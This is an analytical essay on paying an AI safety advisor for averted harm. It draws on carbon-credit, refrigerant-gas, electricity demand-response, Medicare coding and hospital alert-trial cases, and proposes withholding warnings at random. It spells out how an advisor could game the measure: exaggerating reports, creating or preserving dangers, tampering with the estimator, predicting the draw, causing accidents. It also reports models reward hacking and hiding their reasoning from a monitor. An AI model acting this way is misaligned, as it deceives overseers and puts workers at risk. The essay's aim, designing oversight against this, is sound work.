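The simplest way is to exaggerate. Suppose the overseer has a language model read each day's case file, including the advisor's report, and estimate the chance of an accident without a warning. If alarming wording raises the estimate from 0.01 to 0.20 on quiet days, each pointless warning earns 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.14, and 900 of them earn 126. An honest advisor earns 25 a year. The overseer can hide the report from the language model, but then the estimate can't draw on the advisor's information. The estimate b is then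 0.205 on all 200 dangerous-looking days, so the advisor can gain reward by warning on the ones that are harmless.

Choosing overrated cases in this way needs no access to anything, so locking down the reports, sensors and software would make no difference.

An advisor can also skew the records without falsifying any of them. Suppose the overseer classes a day as dangerous-looking if any wind reading passes a limit, and the advisor decides how often to take readings. Taking more readings catches more gusts. If this moves 300 ordinary quiet days into the dangerous-looking group, their baseline becomes 0.205, and a pointless warning on one of them earns the advisor 0.145.

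The overseer might notice that the group has grown and recalculate. The group now holds 100 dangerous days and 400 harmless ones, so the accident rate without warnings is (40 + 4)/500 = 0.088. With this corrected average, a pointless warning still earns 0.028, but a useful warning on a dangerous day now loses 0.062.

Preserving a danger is less conspicuous than causing one by scheduling a heavy lift. Suppose the 100 dangerous days come from 20 faults, each lasting five days unless somebody repairs it. The advisor could recommend a repair on the first day, which would make the other four days quiet. Or it could just tell the crew to stop and inspect, and repeat the warning every morning. Leaving out the cost of the repair itself, the year looks like this:

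| For all 20 faults | Repair on the first day | Warning every day |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 2.8 | 10 |
| Cost of responses, in accidents | 1 | 5 |
| Reward if the overseer sets b each day | 5 | 25 |
| Reward if the overseer sets b once for the whole fault | 36.2 | 25 |

If the baseline b is reset every morning, the advisor earns five times as much by leaving the faults alone. This problem goes away if b is set once, when the fault appears, and all the harm is counted until the fault is gone. For this to work, someone other than the advisor has to notice the fault.

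Dependence works in a similar way over a longer period, because crews who rely on the advisor are in more danger on days when it says nothing. The last and most direct route is to change b itself, which an advisor could do if it had access to the estimator's code or training data. It could do nearly as well if the overseer let it choose among several approved methods, or if it could persuade the people who review its cases.

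An overseer who compares b with what happens on days without a warning might catch exaggerated reports, skewed readings and tampered software. But this comparison would not expose an advisor that had created the danger, because an accident really was 40% likely by the time it gave the warning.

### Inflation without intent

Training can produce all of this without the advisor planning it, even though words like "choosing" and "exaggerating" suggest a plan. If the baseline b depends on how the advisor words its report, the term Σ b(a) ∇π(a) in the policy gradient no longer cancels, and training pushes the advisor towards wording that raises b.

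Suppose the advisor at first uses calm wording in half its reports and alarming wording in the other half, and the alarming wording adds 0.10 to the baseline but changes nothing else. If p is the share of alarming reports and the step size is one, each report raises the log-odds of alarming wording by p(1 − p) × 0.10 on average. If every update equals this average, the share passes 95% after about 250 reports. The advisor doesn't need to know that a baseline exists for this to happen.

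An advisor that understands how the overseer arrives at b could exaggerate the danger deliberately, using a method it had never stumbled on in training, and behave well whenever it expected an audit. Reading the advisor's reasoning for signs of a plan may catch this, but it will find nothing if the advisor's wording merely drifted during training. Comparing reports on similar days from early and late in training should reveal the drift, but an advisor that suspected a test could pass it by writing calm reports.

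Which of these happened makes no difference to the overseer's accounts. It matters more for guessing how far the inflation will go, because drift is limited to what the advisor happens to try.

### Forest credits and the choice of comparison

Institutions have paid for averted harm for decades. Carbon credits for avoided deforestation use almost the same formula as the advisor's reward. Under REDD+ schemes (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), a developer protects a forest and predicts how much of it would have disappeared otherwise. The developer earns credits for the predicted loss minus the actual loss, and sells them to companies that want to offset their emissions.

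In the first generation of these projects, developers largely made the prediction themselves. They picked a reference area, measured its past deforestation and projected that forward, using one of several methods approved by Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits. The environmental scientist Thales West told Eos for *REDD Results and Realities* that developers have an incentive to exaggerate, because a baseline that predicts more deforestation brings more credits.

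West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, examined 26 forest conservation projects in six countries. For each project, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of unprotected areas that had resembled the project area before the project began, and compared forest loss in the two after it began. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Sven Wunder, a co-author, wrote for the forestry research centre CIFOR that only 5.4 million of the 89 million expected credits (6.1%) were likely to represent additional emission cuts. According to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), 68% of the credits came from projects that had no significant effect.

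Wunder gives two main reasons. Developers could choose between very different baselines, and many worked in forests far from roads and markets, which few people were threatening to clear. A remote forest is like a harmless lookalike because it would have stayed standing anyway. A baseline based on more accessible land still gives the developer credit for saving it.

Verra replied in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*. It objected that the study covered only 24 of 93 registered projects, having found no suitable control for two of the 26 it considered. It also objected that the controls matched the projects mainly on physical features, were often hundreds of kilometres away, and combined only one to nine areas each. Verra considered the satellite data unreliable for this purpose, and pointed out that researchers with so much freedom in building controls could pick the result they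 wanted. In December 2023, a group including Ed Mitchard called for West et al. to be retracted or given a major revision, according to the press release *Top scientists issue rebuttal to West et al paper*.

Some of these objections were reasonable, and later studies tested most of them. Tang and colleagues (2025) examined 52 projects, divided into 66 units. According to a summary by iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, 32% of the units had significantly less deforestation than their controls and 17% had more. The researchers estimated that evidence of avoided deforestation backed only 13.2% of tradable credits. In Colombia, most projects had claimed more than ten times the risk that the researchers estimated.

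Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. Their results are more favorable to the projects than those of the 2023 study. They found that 36 of the 44 reduced deforestation, though for most of these the reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The typical project claimed 4.1 times the deforestation it had avoided. Across all the credits, the ratio was 10.7, because a few of the largest issuers exaggerated most. Three projects avoided more deforestation than they claimed.

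They also tested the complaint that public satellite data missed deforestation that the developers' own maps caught. If so, the public data should show lower deforestation rates inside the projects, but the median rate was higher, at 0.26% a year against the developers' 0.17%. West is among the paper's authors, so it isn't a neutral assessment of his earlier work, but this comparison doesn't depend on the choice of controls.

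Verra's best objection is that nobody can observe how much forest would have survived without the project, so some unmeasured local threat might explain the apparent over-crediting. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong such a threat would have to be and concluded that it was unlikely to account for all of the over-crediting.

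For 17 projects, Swinfield and colleagues replaced the ingredients of the independent estimate with the developers' own, one at a time:

| Ingredients of the estimate | Median avoided deforestation, % a year |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.18 |
| Developers' figures for loss inside the project | 0.20 |
| Also the developers' reference areas | 0.64 |
| Also an adjustment for the developers' satellite methods there | 0.35 |
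| Also the developers' forecasting models (the certified claim) | 0.95 |

The reference areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects, and accounted for about 57% of the gap. The satellite methods reduced the gap by 37%, and the forecasting models added 78%. These shares are rough because most of the steps were not statistically significant in so small a sample, and the 78% is the remainder after the other steps.

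The choice of forecast seems to have contributed most to the exaggeration in forest credits, though people usually describe the problem as choosing the wrong forests. Developers had better methods available. In four projects, one of the approved methods gave results close to the independent estimates. An advisor allowed to choose its own estimator from an approved list would be in the same position. Even without fraud, the market could favour exaggeration, because developers who forecast less deforestation had fewer credits to sell. Training can favour exaggeration in much the same way.

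Verra changed the rules in November 2023 with a method called VM0048. Independent data providers now map the risk of deforestation across a whole country or state, and each project receives its share of a fixed total. In a master's thesis, *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*, Pankhurst (2025) applied the method to Colombian projects that other researchers had already evaluated. The baselines fell by 80% on average, and the forecasts came close to the independent estimates. In *VM0048 after two years* (2026), the ratings firm Calyx Global expects 15 Brazilian projects to issue about 40% fewer credits on average.

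That is a large improvement in theory, but as of April 2026 the first credits had not yet appeared. Calyx Global also reports that several projects applied for verification early enough to avoid the new maps for one more round. Of nine projects with pending applications in Peru and three Brazilian states, only three were likely to use the maps. Developers still choose the figures for how much carbon their forests hold and monitor deforestation on their own land. The maps often don't account for land use, so a private forest with secure ownership may get the same baseline as a similar one that settlers are about to clear. Developers no longer control most of the estimate, but they can still profit from knowing which forests the new method gives too high a baseline.

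### Waste gas made to be destroyed

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* describes it as 12,000 times as potent as carbon dioxide over 20 years. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, 19 projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of the scheme's total. Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while a credit for one tonne sold for over €24 at its peak in 2008.

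Factories could claim credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, and the credits were worth enough to make producing the gas profitable. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim the credits.

The clearest case comes from Russia, where factories earned credits under a related scheme, Joint Implementation. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared waste production before and after crediting began. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* (2015) reports that one plant's waste of another greenhouse gas, SF6, rose from 2% to 16.9% of its useful SF6 output. At the old rate, about 88% of that waste would not have been produced. Schneider estimated that Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million extra credits.

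The plant did destroy the gas, which would have damaged the climate if released. But the baseline was wrong because it treated the amount of waste as fixed, when the plant controlled it. Crediting waste only up to its old share of output would have removed most of the incentive to make more. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three Russian projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels. Only 3% of Joint Implementation credits came from projects with international oversight.

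Basing the limit on past production gives factories a reason to raise output earlier, in the years that set the limit. The other Carbon Pulse article describes a study by the research institute RFF, which found that some factories raised HCFC-22 output during 2001–2004, their baseline years. RFF also found that other projects received too few credits, and that the two errors may have cancelled out in total. Even if they did, each factory could still gain by raising its own baseline.

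The European Union stopped accepting credits for destroying the waste gas HFC-23 in its carbon market after May 2013. *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*, from the campaign group EIA, attributes the ban and a revised crediting method to evidence that manufacturers had increased production to earn credits. Without buyers, factories lost the incentive to make extra waste, but they also lost the incentive to destroy the waste they would have made anyway.

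Countries later committed to destroying HFC-23 under the Kigali Amendment, an international agreement on such gases. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) used atmospheric measurements to estimate that emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, still five times the level countries had reported for 2021. UNEP (2026) compares an atmospheric estimate of about 14,200 tonnes a year with between 1,600 and 3,700 from all known sources, and cannot explain the difference. So ending the credits stopped one abuse but did not secure the destruction they had paid for. Atmospheric measurements give a total that no factory can inflate, though the global figure doesn't show which factories are responsible.

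### Electricity customers who raise their own baseline

When a power grid runs short, its operator may pay customers to use less electricity than they otherwise would have. These *demand-response* schemes need a baseline for each customer, and *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) notes that nobody can measure it directly. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (2017) describes California's method. The operator averages the customer's use on ten similar days, then scales the average by how heavily the customer is using electricity a couple of hours before the event. The payment is

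R = π × (q_p / b_p × b_c − q),

where π is the payment per unit saved, q_p is use just before the event, b_p is average use at that hour on the ten days, b_c is average use during the event hours, and q is use during the event. California limits the adjustment to 20% in either direction.

Suppose a customer normally uses 100 units in each period. By running idle machines beforehand, it raises q_p to 120, which raises its baseline to 120. At the paper's retail price of 0.15, the customer pays 3 for the extra 20 units. It receives 16 for them at an average payment of 0.80, and 6 even at the lowest payment of 0.30. In the model, every customer therefore inflates its baseline by the full 20%. The model assumes perfectly calculating customers, but people have tried this in practice. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019) cites two settlements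 that US energy regulators reached in 2013 over attempts to game such schemes.

Households may rarely know about an event early enough to do this. *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (2017) assumes that they don't manipulate their baselines at all, and splits the measured saving into two parts:

measured saving = (baseline − normal use) + (normal use − actual use).

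The second bracket is the real saving, and the first is error. A baseline averaged over ten recent days is right on average but varies a good deal. Suppose every customer would otherwise use 100 units, and half have a baseline of 110 while half have 90. The errors cancel if everyone takes part, but customers with low baselines have less reason to join. If only those with a baseline of 110 join, the operator pays each of them for 10 units they didn't save, even though no customer was dishonest.

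A limit like California's would stop an advisor from inventing danger on quiet days, but it would do nothing about which dangerous-looking days the advisor chooses to warn on. If the overseer has trustworthy historical rates and never lets the baseline b exceed them by more than 20%, b can't pass 0.012 on a quiet day, and a pointless warning then always loses. On a dangerous-looking day the limit is 0.246, and a warning on a harmless lookalike can earn up to 0.186.

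*Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs* (2018) looks for contracts that give customers a reason to reveal their true baselines. Under the 2019 proposal, each customer reports its own baseline, and the proposal shows that exaggeration can be controlled through a penalty and the probability that the customer is called on to save. A simplified version shows why both matter. Suppose the operator calls a customer on one day in ten and pays 0.80 per unit saved. Each unit of exaggeration then earns the customer an average of 0.08 a day. If the customer pays a penalty of 0.10 per unit whenever it isn't called and uses less than it reported, each unit of exaggeration costs an average of 0.09 a day, which is more than it earns.

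The customer could avoid the penalty by wasting electricity to make its report come true. That costs 0.15 per unit on nine days in ten, an average of 0.135, which is still more than the customer gains by exaggerating. But if the operator calls on the customer one day in five, the gain rises to 0.16 and the average cost of wasting electricity falls to 0.12, so exaggeration pays however large the penalty is. These schemes need enough days without an event to check the report, and an overseer who acts on every warning has none.

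### Patients who look sicker on paper

In the US Medicare Advantage programme, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member, based on a prediction of what that person's care should cost. The insurer gains if it spends less. The prediction rises with the seriousness of the member's recorded diagnoses, so recording more illness raises the baseline against which the insurer's spending is compared.

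Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, measured the effect by following counties in which the share of people on private plans changed. Moving people from ordinary Medicare to a private plan should not change the average health of everyone on Medicare in the county, but the recorded risk rose. They estimated that members of private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had under ordinary Medicare. Doctors in ordinary Medicare have little financial reason to record everything they find, so some of the additional diagnoses may be correct, and the baseline can rise without anyone recording a false one.

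In response, federal law requires a uniform cut of at least 5.9% in private plans' risk scores. The cut recovers some of the money, but insurers still earn more for each additional diagnosis, and it leaves those that code modestly worse off.

If an overseer expected exaggeration and took 0.10 off every baseline, an honest warning on a dangerous day would earn 0.15 instead of 0.25, and the advisor could get the other 0.10 back by exaggerating. In 2024, Medicare began phasing in a newer risk formula that drops some diagnoses insurers had wide discretion to record. This reduces the incentive to exaggerate, but it also ignores illness that some members really have.

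### AI models that exploit their scorers

Trained AI models also find ways to raise a score without doing the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes tampered with the code that measured its program's speed instead of making the program faster. METR found exploits of various kinds in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks and in under 1% on a broader set. It suggested that the difference was partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. An overseer might reduce the risk by hiding the details of its estimator from the advisor, but an advisor rewarded after every warning can learn much about b from the rewards alone.

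Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that learned during training to pass coding tests by making the program exit before all the tests had run. Its written reasoning often stated this plan openly, so the cheating was more than unintended drift in its behaviour. When the researchers penalised it heavily for such reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan. Penalising an advisor for stating a plan to exaggerate dangers might likewise lead it to keep exaggerating without stating the plan.

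Neither study tested a model rewarded for averted harm, so neither measures how often an advisor would inflate its baseline. Unlike the Russian factories, the models also did not create problems to earn a reward for solving them. Of the six routes, altering the estimator is closest to what the models did, because they tampered with whatever produced the score.

Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources by training advisors on simulated site-days, running each day with and without a warning. They would reward one group using the true unwarned outcome and another using an estimate from a language model that reads the advisor's reports. If the second group's credited baseline rose during training but the harm it averted did not, that would be baseline inflation. Training a third group with its reports hidden from the estimator would show how much of the rise came from the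 reports' wording and how much from the choice of days.

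## Withholding warnings at random

If an overseer has many similar days at a site, it can withhold the warning on a few of them, chosen at random, and compare those days with the rest. It learns nearly as much this way as it would from repeating a single day without the warning, which is impossible.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The advisor submits a finished warning for a particular site-day, and the system locks it.
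2. A random draw that the advisor can't see or influence suppresses the warning with probability ε, the *withholding rate*. Otherwise the crew receives it as usual.
3. Somebody who doesn't know the result of the draw records whether there was an accident.
4. The overseer takes the average harm on days with a withheld warning and subtracts the average harm on days with a delivered one. The advisor earns this difference, less the cost of a response, for every warning it submitted.

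The draw doesn't depend on anything about the day, so apart from luck the two groups contain the same mix of cases. They match even on things only the advisor can see, which solves the information gap. If the advisor gives its 100 warnings on harmless lookalikes, the withheld days are lookalikes too, and only 1% of them have accidents. The credited baseline is then 0.01 rather than 0.205, so the advisor loses 5 over the year instead of earning 14.5. If it warns on the dangerous days, the baseline is 0.40 and it earns 25, which is the full net benefit.

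A single random draw has to apply to the whole site-day. If the advisor could resubmit a withheld warning twice, with a new draw each time, then at ε = 0.1 the chance of all three attempts being withheld would be one in a thousand, leaving almost no withheld group. A delivered warning still counts as delivered if the crew ignores it, because the warned outcome includes whatever people do about the warning.

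The overseer also has to measure the baseline on the same batch of warnings it rewards. If the overseer measures a baseline of 0.40 one year and reuses it the next, the advisor can switch to lookalikes and earn 0.34 for each one.

### Credit for a single warning

The difference in averages gives the right total for the year, but it doesn't show which warnings were useful. Suppose the advisor warns on all 200 dangerous-looking days. The withheld days average 0.205 accidents and the delivered ones 0.055, so after costs the advisor earns 200 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 20. But each warning earns 0.10 whether it was useful or not, so training that rewards warnings one at a time would reinforce the useless ones along with the useful ones.

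The overseer can instead score each case on its own outcome. With W = 1 if the warning goes out and W = 0 if the draw suppresses it, the credited averted harm is

A = (1 − W) · Y/ε − W · Y/(1 − ε).

Each withheld day represents 1/ε days on which the advisor wanted to warn, so the formula multiplies its harm by 1/ε. Averaged over the draw, the first term is ε · Y(0)/ε = Y(0) and the second is (1 − ε) · Y(1)/(1 − ε) = Y(1), so their difference is exactly the averted harm. Survey statisticians have used this *inverse-probability weighting* since the 1950s, and machine learning researchers use a closely related method called importance sampling. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, gives the usual assessment that the method is unbiased when the data cover every option well but can have extreme variance.

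The variance is easy to see on a dangerous day with ε = 0.1:

| What happens | Probability | Credit | Credit after subtracting 0.40 from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld, accident | 0.04 | +10 | +6 |
| Withheld, no accident | 0.06 | 0 | −4 |
| Delivered, accident | 0.09 | −1.11 | −0.67 |
| Delivered, no accident | 0.81 | 0 | +0.44 |

Both columns of credits average 0.30. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without and with the warning, the variance of the plain credit is

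p₀/ε + p₁/(1 − ε) − (p₀ − p₁)²,

or about 4.0 here. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so cutting ε to 0.01 would raise the variance to about 40.

Subtracting a reference value from Y before weighting, as in the last column, reduces the variance to 2.5. A wrong reference value does not bias the credit. If an alarming report persuades the overseer to use 0.90 instead of 0.40, the credit still averages 0.30, and only its variance increases. So although a language model's reading of the advisor's report is far too easy to inflate to serve as a baseline, it is harmless as a reference value if the overseer fixes it before the draw.

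Even with a variance of 2.5, the credit is very noisy. If the overseer knew that the correct baseline was 0.40, the variance would be 0.09, so an advisor trained on the randomised credit needs about 28 times as many warnings to learn its average reward equally well.

### The price in accidents

With ε = 0.1, the overseer withholds about 10 of the 100 warnings on dangerous days each year. Those 10 days have 4 accidents on average instead of 1, so the measurement costs about 3 extra accidents. The standard error of the difference in averages is

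√(0.40 × 0.60/10 + 0.10 × 0.90/90) = 0.158,

and the 95% interval is about ±0.31. The correct answer is 0.30, and even an estimate of exactly 0.30 would leave zero just inside the interval. After a year of accurate measurement, the overseer still couldn't rule out that the warnings did nothing.

An interval of ±0.1 takes about 96 withheld warnings. How fast the overseer collects them depends on ε:

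| Withholding rate ε | Warnings withheld | Extra accidents | Years at 100 dangerous days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94 | 28 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 96 | 29 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 104 | 31 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 127 | 38 | 2.5 |

Lowering the withholding rate spreads the accidents over more years, but reaching a given precision still takes almost the same number of them. Halving the interval from ±0.1 to ±0.05 takes four times as many. Watching more sites shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of accidents needed. The quality of the estimate doesn't settle whether an overseer may accept these accidents at all.

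### Hospitals that silence some of their alerts

Hospitals have run this experiment on a much larger scale, usually with about half the alerts withheld. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that reads electrocardiograms and flags patients at high risk of dying within 90 days. The trial covered 15,965 patients and 39 doctors in Taiwan. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, the model also read the control group's electrocardiograms, but the doctors didn't see the results until the trial ended.

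In the group with alerts, 3.6% of patients died, against 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.99; a ratio below 1 means a lower rate of death). Most patients never triggered an alert, so this comparison understates the effect on those who did. Among the patients the model flagged, 16% died with an alert and 23% without. With roughly 700 flagged patients in each group, that is about 0.07 deaths averted per alert, give or take 0.04. By the same figures, sending the silent alerts would have averted roughly 50 deaths, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

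Even a trial of this size gives an imprecise estimate of how much to pay. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports an economic analysis that estimated the cost per death averted at $59,500, with an interval from a small saving to $385,950. Several of the trial's authors may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the algorithm.

In *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (American Heart Association, 2023), Lin said that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most from the alerts. Doctors gave intensive care to patients with clear critical symptoms whether or not an alert arrived. An alert about obvious danger averts almost no harm, so an advisor rewarded for averted harm, as measured by withholding warnings at random, would learn to concentrate on danger that people would otherwise miss.

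Kidney alerts did much worse. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. The software assigned each patient to a group once and kept that assignment every time a doctor opened the record. For patients in the control group, it logged alerts but didn't display them. The kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of cases in the alert group and 20.9% in the control group.

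At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died within two weeks, compared with 8.6% of those without. Wilson and colleagues couldn't find the cause and treat the result as a hypothesis to test. But the result shows why an overseer shouldn't assume that a warning at worst wastes time. If the difference is real, those alerts had negative averted harm, and an overseer could not have discovered this from a log of the warned patients alone.

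The alerts did lead doctors to give slightly more fluids and order slightly more tests. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also found, in 2,208 patients, that treatment changed but outcomes didn't improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury but not with fewer deaths. An overseer who based rewards on visible responses to warnings would have rewarded all of these systems.

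Results from newer trials are just as mixed. *Nature Medicine* published the results for CONCERN, an early warning system that uses machine learning on nurses' notes, in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without. But *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports a trial of alerts for weak heart pumping in which 4.3% of patients died with alerts and 4.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors who received those alerts ordered no more heart scans than the others, so the lack of an effect is not very surprising.

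A 2026 evaluation from 11 New Jersey hospitals looks more impressive than most of these trials, but it compares earlier patients with later ones. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced an AI warning system. Any other improvement over the same period would make the system look more effective, a weakness of most estimates from past records.

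### Card payments and phone prompts

Payment companies have a very similar problem, because once they block a suspicious card payment they never learn whether it was fraudulent. Michael Manapat of Stripe described a solution in a talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. Stripe let through a small random share of the payments it would normally block. It weighted each by the inverse of its chance of getting through, so a payment with a 5% chance counts as 20.

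The chance doesn't have to be the same for every payment. Stripe could let borderline payments through more often and blatant fraud very rarely, which limits losses and collects most of the data on the hardest decisions. An overseer can vary ε in the same way if it sets the value for each case before the draw and records it. But the few high-risk cases where a warning is withheld then get very large weights, and one accident among them can dominate the year's estimate.

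Phone apps can withhold prompts far more often, since a person who misses one usually loses only a short walk. In a *micro-randomised trial*, each person is repeatedly assigned at random to get a prompt or not. Zhao credits a series of studies called HeartSteps with helping to establish the design. Klasnja and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, followed 44 adults for six weeks and randomised activity suggestions up to five times a day. A suggestion raised the number of steps in the next half hour by 14% on average, though this fell just short of statistical significance. The increase was 66% at the start and faded over the weeks.

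So an estimate of averted harm becomes outdated. If crews get used to an advisor's warnings as these people got used to their phones, a reward based on the first month's estimate will be too large by the sixth month. The overseer has to keep withholding some warnings at random for as long as it rewards the advisor for averted harm.

### What the advisor can still do

Withholding warnings at random blocks the easiest ways for the advisor to inflate the baseline. The baseline is measured from accidents on days when warnings are withheld, so the advisor can't raise it by writing alarming reports. Choosing cases whose risk is overrated doesn't raise it either, because the withheld group is drawn from the same cases. The advisor also can't pick a flattering comparison group, because that group is chosen at random.

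All of this depends on the draw staying secret. If the advisor works out how the random numbers are generated, it can submit dangerous days when it knows the system will withhold the warning and lookalikes when it knows the warning will go out. If it submits 10 dangerous days and 90 lookalikes this way, the withheld days have an accident rate of 0.40 and the delivered ones 0.01, so the advisor earns 34 over the year without averting any accidents.

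The single-case formula also creates a worse incentive. With ε = 0.1, an accident on a day when the warning is withheld raises the advisor's credit by 10, while preventing one on a warned day raises it by 1.11. An advisor that learned its warning had been withheld, and could still influence the site, would gain nine times as much from causing an accident there as from preventing one elsewhere. The overseer has to hide the result of the draw from the advisor until the day is over and deny it access to the accident log. An advisor that also schedules work or controls equipment probably shouldn't be rewarded this way.

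Withholding warnings at random does not stop the advisor from being rewarded for danger it creates before the draw. An advisor that schedules heavy lifts on 100 quiet days and then warns about them still earns 25. Withholding also raises the number of extra accidents from 9 to 12, because 10 of the crews now get no warning of the danger the advisor created.

Whether the advisor gains by leaving a danger in place depends on how often the overseer draws at random to decide whether to withhold a warning. If the overseer draws every morning, the advisor still earns more reward by repeating a warning about a five-day fault than by recommending a repair. Recommending the repair earns more if the overseer draws once per fault and counts all harm until the fault is gone. But the overseer then has to recognise that Tuesday's warning concerns the same fault as Monday's, and keep the advisor silent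 about a withheld fault for all five days, which is much more harmful than withholding a warning for a single day.

### When people read silence as safety

A good advisor can create the biggest gap unintentionally. Crews who have had reliable warnings for a year may stop checking the scaffolding themselves because they assume that no warning means no danger. When the random draw then withholds a warning, they are in more danger than if the advisor had never existed.

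Suppose this raises the chance of an accident without a warning from 0.40 to 0.60 on dangerous days and from 0.01 to 0.02 on quiet ones. Warned crews still have accidents 10% of the time. The advisor's credit rises from 25 to 100 × (0.60 − 0.10 − 0.05) = 45. The year's real harm, with 10 warnings withheld, is:

| | Accidents or equivalent |
|---|---|
| 10 dangerous days, warning withheld | 6 |
| 90 dangerous days, warning delivered | 9 |
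| 900 quiet days | 18 |
| Responses | 4.5 |
| Total | 37.5 |

Without an advisor the total would be 49, so having one prevents harm worth 11.5 accidents, about a quarter of what it earns.

The randomised estimate is correct here, because crews who have stopped checking do have a 0.60 chance of an accident without the warning. But it measures the harm averted by one more warning when people already rely on the advisor, not the benefit of having the advisor at all. The calculation omits the 9 extra accidents on quiet days because the advisor submitted no warnings on those days.

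A study of colonoscopy suggests that this kind of dependence can develop quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% interval on the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

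If the whole drop came from lost skill or attention, a hospital that compared the AI with its current unassisted examinations would overestimate the AI's benefit by 6 detections per 100. But the study did not randomise doctors to work with or without the AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Six months is also too short to tell whether the drop lasts, and the study counted adenomas found, not cancers that developed later.

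Withheld warnings may also be more dangerous than this comparison suggests. Polish doctors working without the AI knew it was off and could compensate by looking harder, whereas a crew whose warning has been suppressed doesn't know that anything is missing.

Some hospital trials are more exposed to this than others. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the electrocardiogram trial randomised individual patients, so one doctor could have had patients in both groups. If some doctors came to treat the absence of an alert as good news, more patients in the control group would have died than if there had been no alert system, and the trial would overstate the benefit of the alerts. There is no evidence that this happened.

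Wilson and colleagues looked up death rates from two years before the kidney alerts started, a check that any overseer could copy. At the non-teaching hospitals, 8.6% of patients died then, the same as in the silent group during the trial. So doctors there don't seem to have become worse at treating patients without an alert, though they had not had the alerts for long.

An overseer can measure dependence properly by keeping some sites without any advisor. Saudi researchers did something close to this in SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts. They first ran the alert invisibly in 45 wards, then made it visible in five wards at a time, in random order, at two-month intervals, according to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial*. Until the alerts became visible in a ward, its staff had none to depend on there. Among the trial's 60,055 patients, fewer died in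 hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024).

Comparing sites with and without the advisor captures its whole effect, including on quiet days, but it takes more accidents to reach the same precision as withholding individual warnings. Suppose the overseer runs two identical groups of sites for 1,000 site-days each, one with the advisor and one without, and nobody has become dependent on it. The group without the advisor has about 30 more accidents, with a 95% interval of ±14 on that difference. For roughly the same number of accidents, withholding individual warnings would have given ±0.1 on an effect of 0.30, equivalent to ±10 on 30. A sensible overseer might use both methods, withholding warnings at random to train the advisor and keeping a few sites without it to check whether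 its credit has drifted from its real value.

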